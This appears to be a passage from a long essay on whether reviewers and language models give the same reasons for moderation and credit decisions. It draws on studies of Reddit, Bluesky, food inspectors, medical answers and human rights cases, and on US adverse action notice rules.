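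Twenty language models then explained 210 refusals, nearly all of which had several grounds. The share of explanations that cited enough facts to reverse the refusal if those facts changed ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five strongest commercial models averaged 84% on refusals with four or more grounds. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully cited at least one true ground, changing every cited fact would still have left the person refused. Another language model extracted the cited facts, but its conclusions matched the author's on 95% of a sample of 200.

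Three language models acting as judges rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but those ratings did little to separate the useful explanations from the useless ones. When Arunkumar V instead asked the judges whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the best judge separated the two groups almost perfectly.

Telling the models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of adequate explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. But most of the smaller ones also cited more irrelevant facts. In a test on three small models, the best method, which averaged 95%, was to compute the full list of grounds with ordinary software and ask the model only to put it into words. The invented lender could do the same with its three clauses. But its refusals come from a trained model, so the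 computed list would show which clauses the applicant fails, not why the model refused the application.

The reproduction rate compares only main clauses, so it is also harder to interpret when several grounds are valid. In a separate test on an artificial rule system, Arunkumar V told five small models that the order of the rules had no meaning. When each model's most frequent choice was a single ground, pairs of models named the same one 60–80% of the time, compared with 37–48% by chance. They favoured striking grounds, such as sending data to an unknown website. Two deciders may therefore agree on the main reason because it stands out, not because it matters more. A lender could raise agreement on the main clause to nearly 100% by telling everyone to cite the first clause that applies, but the applicant would still be refused twice. Comparing the full lists of clauses would reveal the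 omission.

### Reddit's audit of decisions that rules could support

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue that agreement with human moderators is the wrong way to judge a moderation model. If the rules support both keeping and removing a post, a model that keeps it has made no error, even if the moderator removed it. They propose asking whether the written rules could support the model's decision. Both work for Reddit, where volunteer moderators write rules for their own communities in addition to the company's sitewide policy.

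A second language model, the auditor, receives the post, the rules, past decisions and the decision under review. It sets out the logic, cites a rule, considers whether the rules would also support the opposite decision, and assigns one of three levels:

- Robustly defensible: an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- Plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
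- Indefensible: no rule authorises the decision, the post complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on something that isn't in the rules.

The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions in the first two levels. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the auditor judges that the rules would also support the opposite decision. O'Herlihy and Català set targets of at least 90% for the first index and at most 15% for the second.

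They applied the method to more than 193,000 decisions that models had made offline, none of which affected real users. One main sample was random, and the other deliberately included more contested cases.

| | Random sample (26,902) | Contested sample (19,899) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score against human moderators | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
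| Missed removals that the rules could support | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Model and moderator agree, but the auditor finds the decision indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

A missed removal is a post that the model kept and the moderator removed. The auditor judged that the rules could support about four in five of these decisions. O'Herlihy and Català attribute them either to ambiguous rules or to moderators enforcing unwritten norms. They don't report how many fall into each group, although a community would fix the first by clarifying its rules and the second by publishing its norms.

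O'Herlihy and Català also suggest letting models act alone only in communities that meet both targets. Those communities accounted for 78.6% of decisions in one test. They report that this cut the risk of indefensible decisions by 64.9%, but the rates they give fell from 5.66% to 2.72%, a cut of 52%.

The most useful experiment concerns r/AskReddit, a large community that has refined its rules for more than a decade. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions three times, with a different amount of rule text each time. The Ambiguity Index was 18.2% with only the rule titles. Adding brief descriptions and examples accounted for most of the reduction, lowering it to 8.8%, and the full text, with exceptions and worked cases, lowered it to 7.4%. The change was largest for removals, where ambiguity fell from 32.0% to 10.2% with the descriptions and no further with the full text. Defensibility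 rose only slightly, from 97.4% to 98.1%.

### Problems with the Reddit figures

The headline result is a gap of 33 to 46.6 percentage points between the Defensibility Index and the F1 score. These are different quantities. The Defensibility Index is a share of all decisions. F1 leaves out the posts that both deciders kept:

F1 = 2 × joint removals / (model's removals + moderator's removals)

In the earlier sample of 200 posts, the platform's model and the reviewer agreed on 190, but only two of those were removals. Each also removed five posts that the other kept, so F1 is 4/14, or 29%. If an auditor could defend every one of the model's decisions, the gap would be 71 points, even though the model and the reviewer disagreed on only ten posts.

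Plain percent agreement is a fairer comparison. O'Herlihy and Català count 6,760 disagreements in the contested sample. If those are all the disagreements, the model and the moderators agreed on 66% of posts, and the gap shrinks from 33 points to 21. There will always be some gap, because the Defensibility Index accepts either verdict when the rules support both.

The four-in-five figure depends on the auditor, though not on F1. It also covers only decisions to keep a post, which are easier to defend than removals because the auditor needs only to find no clear violation, while a removal needs a rule that authorises it. The figure would be more informative if the auditor had also assessed the moderators' removals of the same posts.

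To validate the auditor, 121 people rated how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's levels, but with so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. A rank correlation also measures only how similarly people and the auditor ordered the cases. If people were consistently stricter than the auditor, the correlation could be just as high while the true share of defensible decisions was much lower than the auditor's levels imply.

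One of the study's answers to the charge of circularity seems backwards. O'Herlihy and Català argue that defensibility would be low if the auditor simply favoured the moderation model's decisions, and they observe that it is high. But an auditor that favoured those decisions would find more of them defensible. They acknowledge that the risk of circularity is greater when the same underlying model fills both roles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite filled both in one calibration exercise on the contested sample.

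The claim about stability has a simpler problem, which is that the decision is an input to the audit and the auditor never makes it again. O'Herlihy and Català ran the audit 1,000 times on each of 100 cases, half of them chosen because earlier results had flipped. They report that the decisions were "perfectly stable" at the lowest randomness setting, with 84,000 approvals, 16,000 removals and no changes. Feeding in 84 approvals and 16 removals 1,000 times each must produce those totals.

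The auditor's assessment varied a lot between runs, even though the decision and the post stayed the same. In 44 of the 100 cases, it rated the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs. O'Herlihy and Català attribute most of this variation to ambiguous rules, partly because these cases remained about one and a half times as variable as the others at every randomness setting. But the same pattern would appear if the auditor were bad at judging certain kinds of case.

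Most of these criticisms do not undermine the r/AskReddit experiment, because it compares the same auditor's judgments under different versions of the rules. But it still measures a language model's judgments of ambiguity in one unusually well-documented community. Longer text might make the auditor more confident without making two people more likely to agree. Having blind reviewers decide a few hundred of the same posts under each version of the rules would show whether this happens.

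### Breaking a policy into parts that reviewers can check

Moderation clauses often pack several tests into one sentence, which makes it hard to see where two readers part ways. Suppose the platform bans graphic injuries, but allows them in medical or news posts unless the post is on a children's channel. A reviewer can turn this into three questions:

1. Does the post show a graphic injury?
2. Is its purpose medical or journalistic?
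3. Is it on a children's channel?

The ban does not apply if the answer to the second question is yes and the answer to the third is no. Two reviewers who reach different verdicts may disagree only about the post's purpose, which the user can then explain on appeal.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, did this systematically with public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They started with 186 statements about nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, kept those that someone could check against an image, its text and a little context, and merged duplicates, which left 24. Experts split these into 93 small rules about content, context or purpose, and identified 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, determine whether it applies, make it stricter or looser, or operate independently.

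Two trained experts did the splitting separately, and a third then settled their differences. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 on the type of rule and 0.76 on the type of relation. Still, even specialists working slowly on the text alone read the structure of some policies differently.

Lu and colleagues then built 2,166 cases, each with an image and text. In 1,248 of them, the correct answer is that nobody can decide yet, because the audience or purpose is missing. A reviewer can resolve these cases by asking for the missing fact, because the rule itself is not vague. They removed cases in which the policy itself supported incompatible readings, so the benchmark provides little evidence about vague clauses.

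The table gives the best scores among ten models and the average scores of two human experts on a smaller set of cases. All are F1 scores averaged across the possible answers, and a perfect score is 100.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which small rules a post meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
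| Decide once the audience and purpose are known | 67.1 | 91.5 |

The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better. Giving the models the full list of rules and relations didn't reliably help them judge whether they had enough information, as scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. The breakdown may be more useful as a form for human reviewers, who would answer each question before giving a verdict. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether using such a form makes ordinary moderators agree more often.

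### How much detail a rule should have

Adding detail seems to help most when a clause is little more than a label. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) compared short definitions with fuller policies that a language model had researched and drafted. The fuller policies raised moderation scores from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another, with the biggest gains in subjective categories such as harassment. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that detailed rules made different models agree more, particularly on borderline posts, but adding only the rationale behind a rule had little effect.

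Rewording a rule to make readers agree can also change what it requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), small edits to five rules reduced disagreement among language models almost to zero. But one of the original rules only prohibited a model from promoting or condoning something, while the revised version required it to "discourage and oppose" it. A neutral answer that satisfies the original rule would break the revised one. Nakamura and colleagues describe the extreme case of a rule that relies on counting keywords. Everyone would get the same answer, but the count might have little to do with what the rule was meant to catch.

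Detailed rules also become outdated. Dong and colleagues point out that flexible wording lets a rule cover technology and circumstances its drafters didn't foresee. O'Herlihy and Català add that very specific rules create loopholes, which is why Reddit prefers broad principles. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's wider values, because AI "can only look backward".

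Dong and colleagues found little support for another argument for vagueness, that people who disagree about details can still accept the same broad rule. In public consultations on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, proposals that simulated raters scored as more ambiguous did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, ambiguous statements drew less strong agreement and did not win over many opponents. These were online discussions rather than negotiations over a platform's rules, but the results weaken the case for leaving a clause vague to gain broader support.

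The invented lender's clause (b) shows the trade-off. "Under 24 months" is easy to reproduce but shuts out the newcomer with ten years of paid rent. "Insufficient credit history" would let one reviewer count the rent and another ignore it. The lender could keep the 24-month limit and publish an exception for people who can show two years of rent or utility payments. That leaves reviewers less freedom than the vague version, but applicants would know what evidence to send and a second reviewer could check the result. If the lender wants discretion for cases it can't foresee, it can say so in the rule and require reviewers to record which facts persuaded them.

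Some ambiguity will remain, and a company should allow for it when it reports agreement. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a result twice, counting every ambiguous case first one way and then the other. In the earlier test, a blind reviewer reproduced 33 of the platform's 80 removals, or 41%. Suppose the rule supports more than one answer in 14 of the 80, including four of the 33 matches. Counting all 14 as failures gives 29 of 80, or 36%, and counting them all as matches gives 43 of 80, or 54%. Even on the higher count, the reviewer fails to reproduce the model's decision and main clause in 37 removals, and ambiguity can't explain those failures.

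## How often reviewers and models give the same reasons

The 41% reproduction rate in the earlier examples came from an invented platform. The studies below, from restaurant kitchens, online communities, medicine and human rights law, measure only parts of the real rate. Several show how often trained people agree with each other, which is the benchmark for a model.

### Paired inspectors in King County

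Health inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, apply a long written food code to about 11,000 businesses. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes an experiment that the county ran with Stanford University, starting in 2014. Daniel Ho is a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias managed the county's food programme. The county randomly assigned half its inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored violations independently, and then compared their answers.

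The pairs cited major code items differently in 60% of inspections, even when they saw identical conditions and agreed about the food risks. Agreement about the risks is the closest equivalent here to agreement on a verdict, but Ho and Elias give no percentage for it. In one of Ho's examples, two inspectors watched the same Caesar dressing being made with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation. He attributes such differences partly to how serious each inspector thought a risk was and partly to how each read the code (the federal model code is nearly 800 pages long).

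The 60% is less bad than it sounds because each inspection covers many items. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, analysed 378 of the paired inspections, each with 52 code items. The rate at which the two inspectors disagreed on a single item ranged from almost zero to roughly 14%, depending on the item. If two inspectors differed on each item 2% of the time, independently, they would differ on at least one of the 52 items in 65% of inspections (1 − 0.98⁵²). The county could then truthfully report either 98% agreement on items or 35% agreement on whole inspections.

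A restaurant owner could not use either figure to judge how reliable a citation is. The 98% counts it as agreement when neither inspector cites an item, and the 35% counts a whole inspection as a disagreement if the inspectors differ on a single item.

After allowing for how often inspectors cite each item, Ashwood and colleagues found that the odds that inspectors agreed were about 80% higher for critical items, which are more directly linked to illness. A platform might similarly find that reviewers reproduce its reasons more reliably for threats than for rudeness, so it should publish a separate agreement rate for each clause.

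These pairs walked round the kitchen together, so each inspector could see what the other was looking at. A blind reviewer of a loan file would not have that advantage. Inspectors working alone show lasting differences in how they score. When the county moved its inspectors to new areas, each inspector's average score stayed close to its earlier level, and scores differed much more between inspectors than between areas.

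Ho's *Does peer review work?* lists many other officials who apply the same law inconsistently. Among New York immigration judges who heard over a hundred asylum cases, one granted 6% of claims and another 91%, although the office assigned cases without regard to their merits. But these figures compare verdicts on different cases, so they don't show whether two judges would give the same reason for refusing the same person.

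Agreement between people can also improve. Inspectors in the trial later detected 17–19% more violations, mainly because those who had been reluctant to cite violations began citing them, and their inspections became more consistent. The county wrote standards for common items that inspectors scored inconsistently, although Ho and Elias say substantial variation remained. A lender that compared its model only with untrained reviewers could therefore be setting the model a low standard.

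### Moderators who overrule each other on Reddit

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreements between moderators in 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. Many of these communities discuss politics or controversial subjects. The logs cover 4.3 million approvals and removals over the five years up to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A comment counts as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took conflicting actions on it.

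Alipour and colleagues say that moderators disputed one in seven cases. They give the underlying figure, 13.5%, as a share of logged actions. Every disputed comment has at least two actions, so on that count moderators disputed at most about 8% of comments. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. (Alipour and colleagues also attribute 54% of the disputed activity to cases with no bot at all, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%.)

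Many of the bots matched keywords. One removed a comment containing the words "too entrenched in education" because it found the letters "tren", which were on a list for enforcing a ban on transgender topics. The log recorded both the ban and the matching letters, so it accurately showed why the bot had removed the comment. Anyone who read that reason next to the comment could see that the ban didn't apply.

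Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 16%, had an interpretable reason attached to any of the actions, and many of those reasons concerned the whole thread rather than the comment. Among the reasons that concerned the comment itself, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Moderators rarely disputed removals for formatting, which is easy to check.

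These figures show which clauses attract disputes over the verdict, but not how often two moderators would cite the same clause. The second moderator could also see that someone had already acted, and probably stepped in because the action looked wrong. In 11,587 cases where one human moderator contradicted another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experts were correcting less experienced colleagues. But senior moderators may feel freer to overrule others, and 51 days is a small difference in a group whose start dates span 13 years.

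Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models each community's description and rules, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove a comment. The sample had equal numbers of approvals and removals, so guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.50. Llama 70B, the best of the six, scored 0.61 on decisions that human moderators hadn't disputed and about 0.51 on those they had disagreed about. The models had neither the surrounding thread nor the moderators' knowledge of their community, and newer models might do better. Still, an outside reviewer with only the comment and the rules would face some of the same difficulties.

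### The Bluesky benchmark

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, published in 2026, has both human verdicts and models' cited rules for posts on the social network Bluesky. The researchers collected 4,000 posts in four equal groups:

- random posts;
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful;
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled those; and
- posts from verified organisations.

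Two of the researchers independently judged whether each post was safe and chose labels for any harm. A third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which is high for moderation.

The mix of posts probably raised the overall kappa. The final human verdict was "unsafe" for 84% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, 35% of the similar ones, 2.7% of the random ones (27 of 1,000) and none of those from the organisations. Telling an obvious violation from a museum's announcement is easy, and the overall kappa covers these easy cases as well as the harder ones. So few of the random posts were unsafe that a few disagreements could lower kappa sharply on ordinary traffic. The annotators were also colleagues on one project, and none were professional moderators.

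The same data give the verdict part of a reproduction rate. A model's precision is the share of the posts it flagged that people also judged unsafe. These are the figures for models that had the full policy:

| Model | Random posts: flags that people confirmed | Posts Bluesky had already labelled: flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 88% |
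| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 87% |

A reproduction rate can't exceed the share of verdicts that reviewers confirm, so on random posts the best of these models would reach at most 55%, even if reviewers agreed with its reason every time they confirmed its verdict. Each percentage for random posts is based on only a few dozen flags, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But the gap between the two columns is large, and it shows how much better a platform could make its model look by testing it only on posts that another system had already caught.

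The policy had 177 rules. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took 78 from Hive, a company whose software applies six of Bluesky's nine main labels. A user who read only Bluesky's own guidelines would not find those 78 rules.

To compare reasons, the researchers had models quote the rules behind their verdicts on the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, then counted how often each model cited each rule. The rank correlation between Gemma 4's and Qwen 3.5's counts was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they chose different labels. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the figures were 0.87 and 0.48.

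Similar totals don't show that two models gave the same reason for the same post. If one model cites the rule on rudeness for post 1 and the rule on intolerance for post 2, and another does the reverse, their totals are identical but their reasons never match. About 40% of the rules were never cited by either Gemma or Qwen, and if the calculation included them, they would have counted as agreement and could have raised the correlation. The correlation is lower for different labels partly because a model that calls a post pornographic will naturally cite the rule on pornography.

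Two of the researchers then reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed. For each post, they judged which model had made the better decision and which had better supported its decision from the policy, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. The agreement between the two researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for policy support. One post aimed a crude sexual insult at Christ and at the reader. Gemma labelled it as intolerance towards Christians, and Qwen as rude. One researcher accepted both models' decisions and both sets of reasons, and the other preferred Gemma on both questions.

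These kappas aren't comparable with the 0.81, because they cover only posts that two models had already disagreed on and they allow four answers. The two researchers also assessed reasons they were shown, which is easier than producing reasons without seeing any and could lead to a different answer. For posts that one model called rude and the other called safe, the researchers agreed on which model had better policy support in 60% of cases, but on which had made the better decision in only 40%. So people can agree that an argument fits the rules better and still disagree about what to do with the post.

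### Clinicians and models reviewing medical answers

The clearest case-by-case comparison of human and model reasons comes from medicine. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether a chatbot's answer to a patient left out important information. They compared the models' verdicts and explanations with what clinicians had already written about the same questions, so the models couldn't have influenced the clinicians.

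| Shared verdict | Same reasons | Partly the same | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (8,725 pairs) | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete (6,211 pairs) | 49.4% | 1.3% | 49.3% |

One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician and the model both called it incomplete, but for different reasons. The clinician thought it should have warned against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The model's comments listed missing advice about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as preeclampsia. Someone who revised the answer using only the model's comments would have left out the clinician's warning.

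The models also called 3,440 answers incomplete that the clinicians' standard counted as complete, so clinicians confirmed 8,725 of the models' 12,165 adverse verdicts, or 72%. Multiplying 72% by 24.6% gives 18%, a rough equivalent of the reproduction rate. Counting partial matches as well raises it to 50%. The result depends heavily on how similar two reasons have to be to count as a match, as in the example of clauses and headings.

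The matching rule was lenient in that it gave a model full credit for finding everything the clinician had found, however many other complaints the model added. In a refusal letter, those extra complaints could lead an applicant to collect unnecessary evidence.

Other features of the study could have made agreement lower than it would be in lending or moderation. The three models were Llama 3.3, a medical model called OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini, all well behind the best current ones. They were poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, scoring from 0.49 to 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the larger dataset, 77% of answers were incomplete, so a model could often match the clinicians' verdict by chance. Models that were better at the task might also give more of the same reasons as the clinicians.

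The models and the clinicians weren't applying the same published rule. DeLucia and colleagues gave the models scoring rubrics, some based on general scales of harm. The clinicians in one dataset had recorded omissions and how serious they were, while those in the other had written a checklist for each question. For the second dataset, another model, GPT-4.1, then marked answers against the checklist to produce the "clinician" verdicts. The different instructions may therefore explain some of the differences in reasons.

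GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models under test, sorted the pairs of reasons by how well they matched. Two researchers had given it ten worked examples for each kind of shared verdict. If it often confused partial matches with full ones, the 24.6% figure could be substantially wrong.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. DeLucia and colleagues say they left one set of results out of the comparison of reasons because the models in that set had received the clinicians' own checklists. That should leave 23,472 pairs of verdicts, but the reported groups add up to 27,135, close to the total with that set included. If it was included, it probably raised the agreement on reasons, since the models would have been working from the clinicians' own criteria.

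### Two studies of the European Court of Human Rights

Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights suit this kind of research because the rule is public and the Court explains its decisions at length. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, researchers trained a small language model to predict from the text of a case whether the Court had found a violation. They used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages behind its predictions.

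A legal expert read only the extracts from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The extracts failed both tests in nine of the ten cases for ISR and seven of the ten for MaRC. Yet MaRC was the best of all the methods tested at finding the passages that influenced the model, scoring 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness on versions of those faithfulness measures where 1 is the best score.

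The extracts often made no sense, with stray dates and fragments such as "stated that, based". A lawyer can't agree or disagree with a fragment like that, so the result is better evidence about these extraction methods than about how a current language model would explain a decision in full sentences.

Another expert picked out passages by hand from the same ten cases, choosing fewer and longer ones, often whole paragraphs, and keeping the order of events clear. But the expert already knew which article was at issue and that the Court had found a violation. Someone deciding the case without that knowledge might have chosen different facts, including some that suggested there was no violation.

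*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* describes a test of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, on freedom of expression cases. The model received the facts and relevant national law as set out in each judgment, and had to write an assessment and predict the outcome. The researchers then compared the numbered paragraphs of the facts it cited with those the Court cited.

The paragraphs cited by the Court and the model overlapped with an F1 of 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the instructions. The Court cited about 13 paragraphs per case and the model about 21, so an F1 of 0.52 means they shared about nine. The model found 81–86% of the cited paragraphs that were available to it, but it also cited many that the Court hadn't relied on. An explanation like this would probably give an applicant the facts that mattered, mixed with about a dozen that didn't.

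The Court never saw the model's answers, so the two sets of reasons are independent. However, the judges had the parties' arguments and all the evidence, while the model had a summary written by the Court. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, the model's answer suggested that the restriction had probably been unlawful. The Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because neither side had disputed the point, information that was not available to the model.

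The model predicted 77–82% of outcomes correctly across the three sets of instructions, but the Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been about as accurate. Three law students scored how fully the model covered each step of the Court's reasoning. Their scores averaged 4.27 out of 5 when the model's prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. A platform therefore can't assume that its model's reasons are good just because the verdicts are usually right.

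The students could see the Court's own assessment as they scored, so their scores don't show what they would have written themselves. They also used the scale differently from one another. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, partly because nearly all the scores were high.

### When reviewers see the model's answer first

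In ordinary appeals, reviewers see the model's answer, so it matters how far they defer to it. None of the studies above compared reviewers who saw the answer with reviewers who didn't, so they provide only indirect evidence of deference.

The Reddit logs show that people will overrule software, at least when its mistakes are obvious, but that they left most of its decisions in place. Bots took about 1.9 million of the logged actions, while all the disputes involving a bot contain only about 267,000 actions, including those taken by humans. The logs don't show whether moderators checked the other decisions and agreed, deferred to the bots, or never looked, or how often the bots were right.

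The inspectors in King County clearly learned from one another's answers, since those who had cited few violations began to cite more. The exercise was meant to have this effect, and the discussions gave them reasons to change. But if people can move towards a colleague's reading of a rule, some of a company's reviewers will probably move towards a model's, whether or not it is correct.

Reviewers may also respond to the consequences of a citation. When King County began displaying restaurant ratings to the public, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Independent observers, who gave the restaurants no report, found no matching improvement in how staff handled food. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings had made inspectors more lenient. A reviewer who knows that overturning a refusal will count against the lender's model might feel similar pressure, even without seeing the model's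 reasons.

The platform from the earlier examples could measure deference by adding a third group to the randomised comparison of reviewers who do and don't see the original decision. This group would see the model's verdict but not its reasons, which would show the effect of the verdict alone. Reviewers who agree with a removal might, for example, name the model's main clause 55% of the time when they work blind and 75% of the time when they see its reasons.

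Deference would explain only part of that 20-point difference. The model's reason may have helped reviewers notice a slur they had missed, or the post may break two clauses and the reviewers adopted the one the model cited. To tell these explanations apart, the platform could replace the model's reason in some test cases with a clause that experts agree does not apply. If reviewers who don't see that clause suggested cite it in 2% of those cases, and reviewers who do see it endorse it in 30%, most of those endorsements come from seeing it. The platform should run this test on old or invented cases, so that no user loses an appeal because of a planted mistake.

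### How close each study comes to a blind test

A full test of blind reproduction needs a published rule, people who answer without seeing the model's answer, and a case-by-case comparison of their reasons with the model's. No study covered here meets all three conditions and also has reviewers work from the same file as the model.

| Study | Is the rule public? | Did people answer without seeing the model's answer? | Did anyone compare human and model reasons case by case? |
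|---|---|---|---|
| King County inspectors (Ho and Elias) | Yes | No model took part | No, only people's citations |
| Reddit logs (Alipour and colleagues) | Partly, since bots also used keyword lists | No, people were often reversing a bot | No |
| Bluesky benchmark | Partly, since 78 rules came from a vendor | Yes for verdicts, no when judging reasons | No, only models' total citations |
| Medical answers (DeLucia and colleagues) | No, the models used researchers' rubrics | Yes | Yes, using a language model |
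| Human rights cases, extracted passages | Yes | One expert did, but knew the Court's verdict | Only in general terms |
| Human rights cases, GPT-5.4 | Yes | Yes, the Court did | Yes, for the facts cited |

The GPT-5.4 study comes closest, but every case concerned the same article, so it can't show whether a person and a model would choose the same clause from several. The Bluesky benchmark could test this with modest extra work. Its annotators have already given blind verdicts, and its models have quoted the rules they relied on. New annotators, using only Bluesky's published rules, would need to name the main rule for each post they judged unsafe, and the models would have to answer again under the same rules. Gemma 4 flagged about 930 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, and a similar number of flagged posts would be enough to estimate its reproduction rate on such posts to within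 about three percentage points.

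## Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell them why or that they can ask for the reasons. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Lawyers call the letter sent to the applicant an adverse action notice and the reasons in it the principal reasons. Those reasons must describe what the lender actually considered, even if a second person would not reach them from the same file.

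### What the notice must contain

The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender takes adverse action, the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. It doesn't include refusing more credit to a customer who is already behind on payments.

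The lender can send the reasons automatically or tell the applicant how to get them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires in Regulation B, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, that the statement be specific and indicate the principal reasons. It isn't enough for a lender to write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. For the invented lender, "refused under our lending policy" would be inadequate, but "refused because of your debt-to-income ratio" would be specific enough.

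The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile". If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed.

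Shanklin and colleagues read these provisions as a legal requirement of faithfulness, and it is hard to read them any other way. However, the commentary requires little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented lender could write "debt-to-income ratio" instead of "clause (a), debt payments of 45% against a limit of 43%". The applicant would know which entry to look up, but not what figure the lender had used or how far over the limit it was.

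The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to it, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score rather than the refusal, and the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the principal reasons.

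### Two permitted methods can give different main reasons

The commentary describes two ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Lenders may use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

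Suppose the invented lender used a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 100 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 28 | 40 |
| Past defaults | 45 | 39 | 42 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 120 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant is 15 points short on debts and 13 short on credit history, which makes debts the main reason, but compared with all applicants the shortfalls are 18 and 25, which makes it credit history. A careful lender would list both factors either way. But the reproduction rate is based only on the main reason, and two people who used the same scorecard and followed the commentary would disagree on that reason if they chose different comparison groups.

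### Withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying that a model was too complicated to explain. Explanation tools like SHAP and LIME only approximate the model, so in a footnote the Bureau said it expected lenders to be able to validate the approximation and warned that this might be impossible for some models.

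In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) considered whether a lender using artificial intelligence could rely on the checklist of reasons in the Bureau's sample forms when none of them accurately described the decision. The commentary on those forms, which the earlier circular quotes, already bars lenders from ticking the closest reason if it is not the factor they used.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and lists them in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents that the Bureau decided not to enforce while it reviewed them. The withdrawal may not be final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

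The Act, the regulation and the commentary that the circulars interpreted still require specific and accurate reasons, but the withdrawal removed the Bureau's explicit warning about explanation tools. A lender that uses SHAP must still name the factors its model actually scored, and it can hardly know that it has done so without checking SHAP's output against the model.

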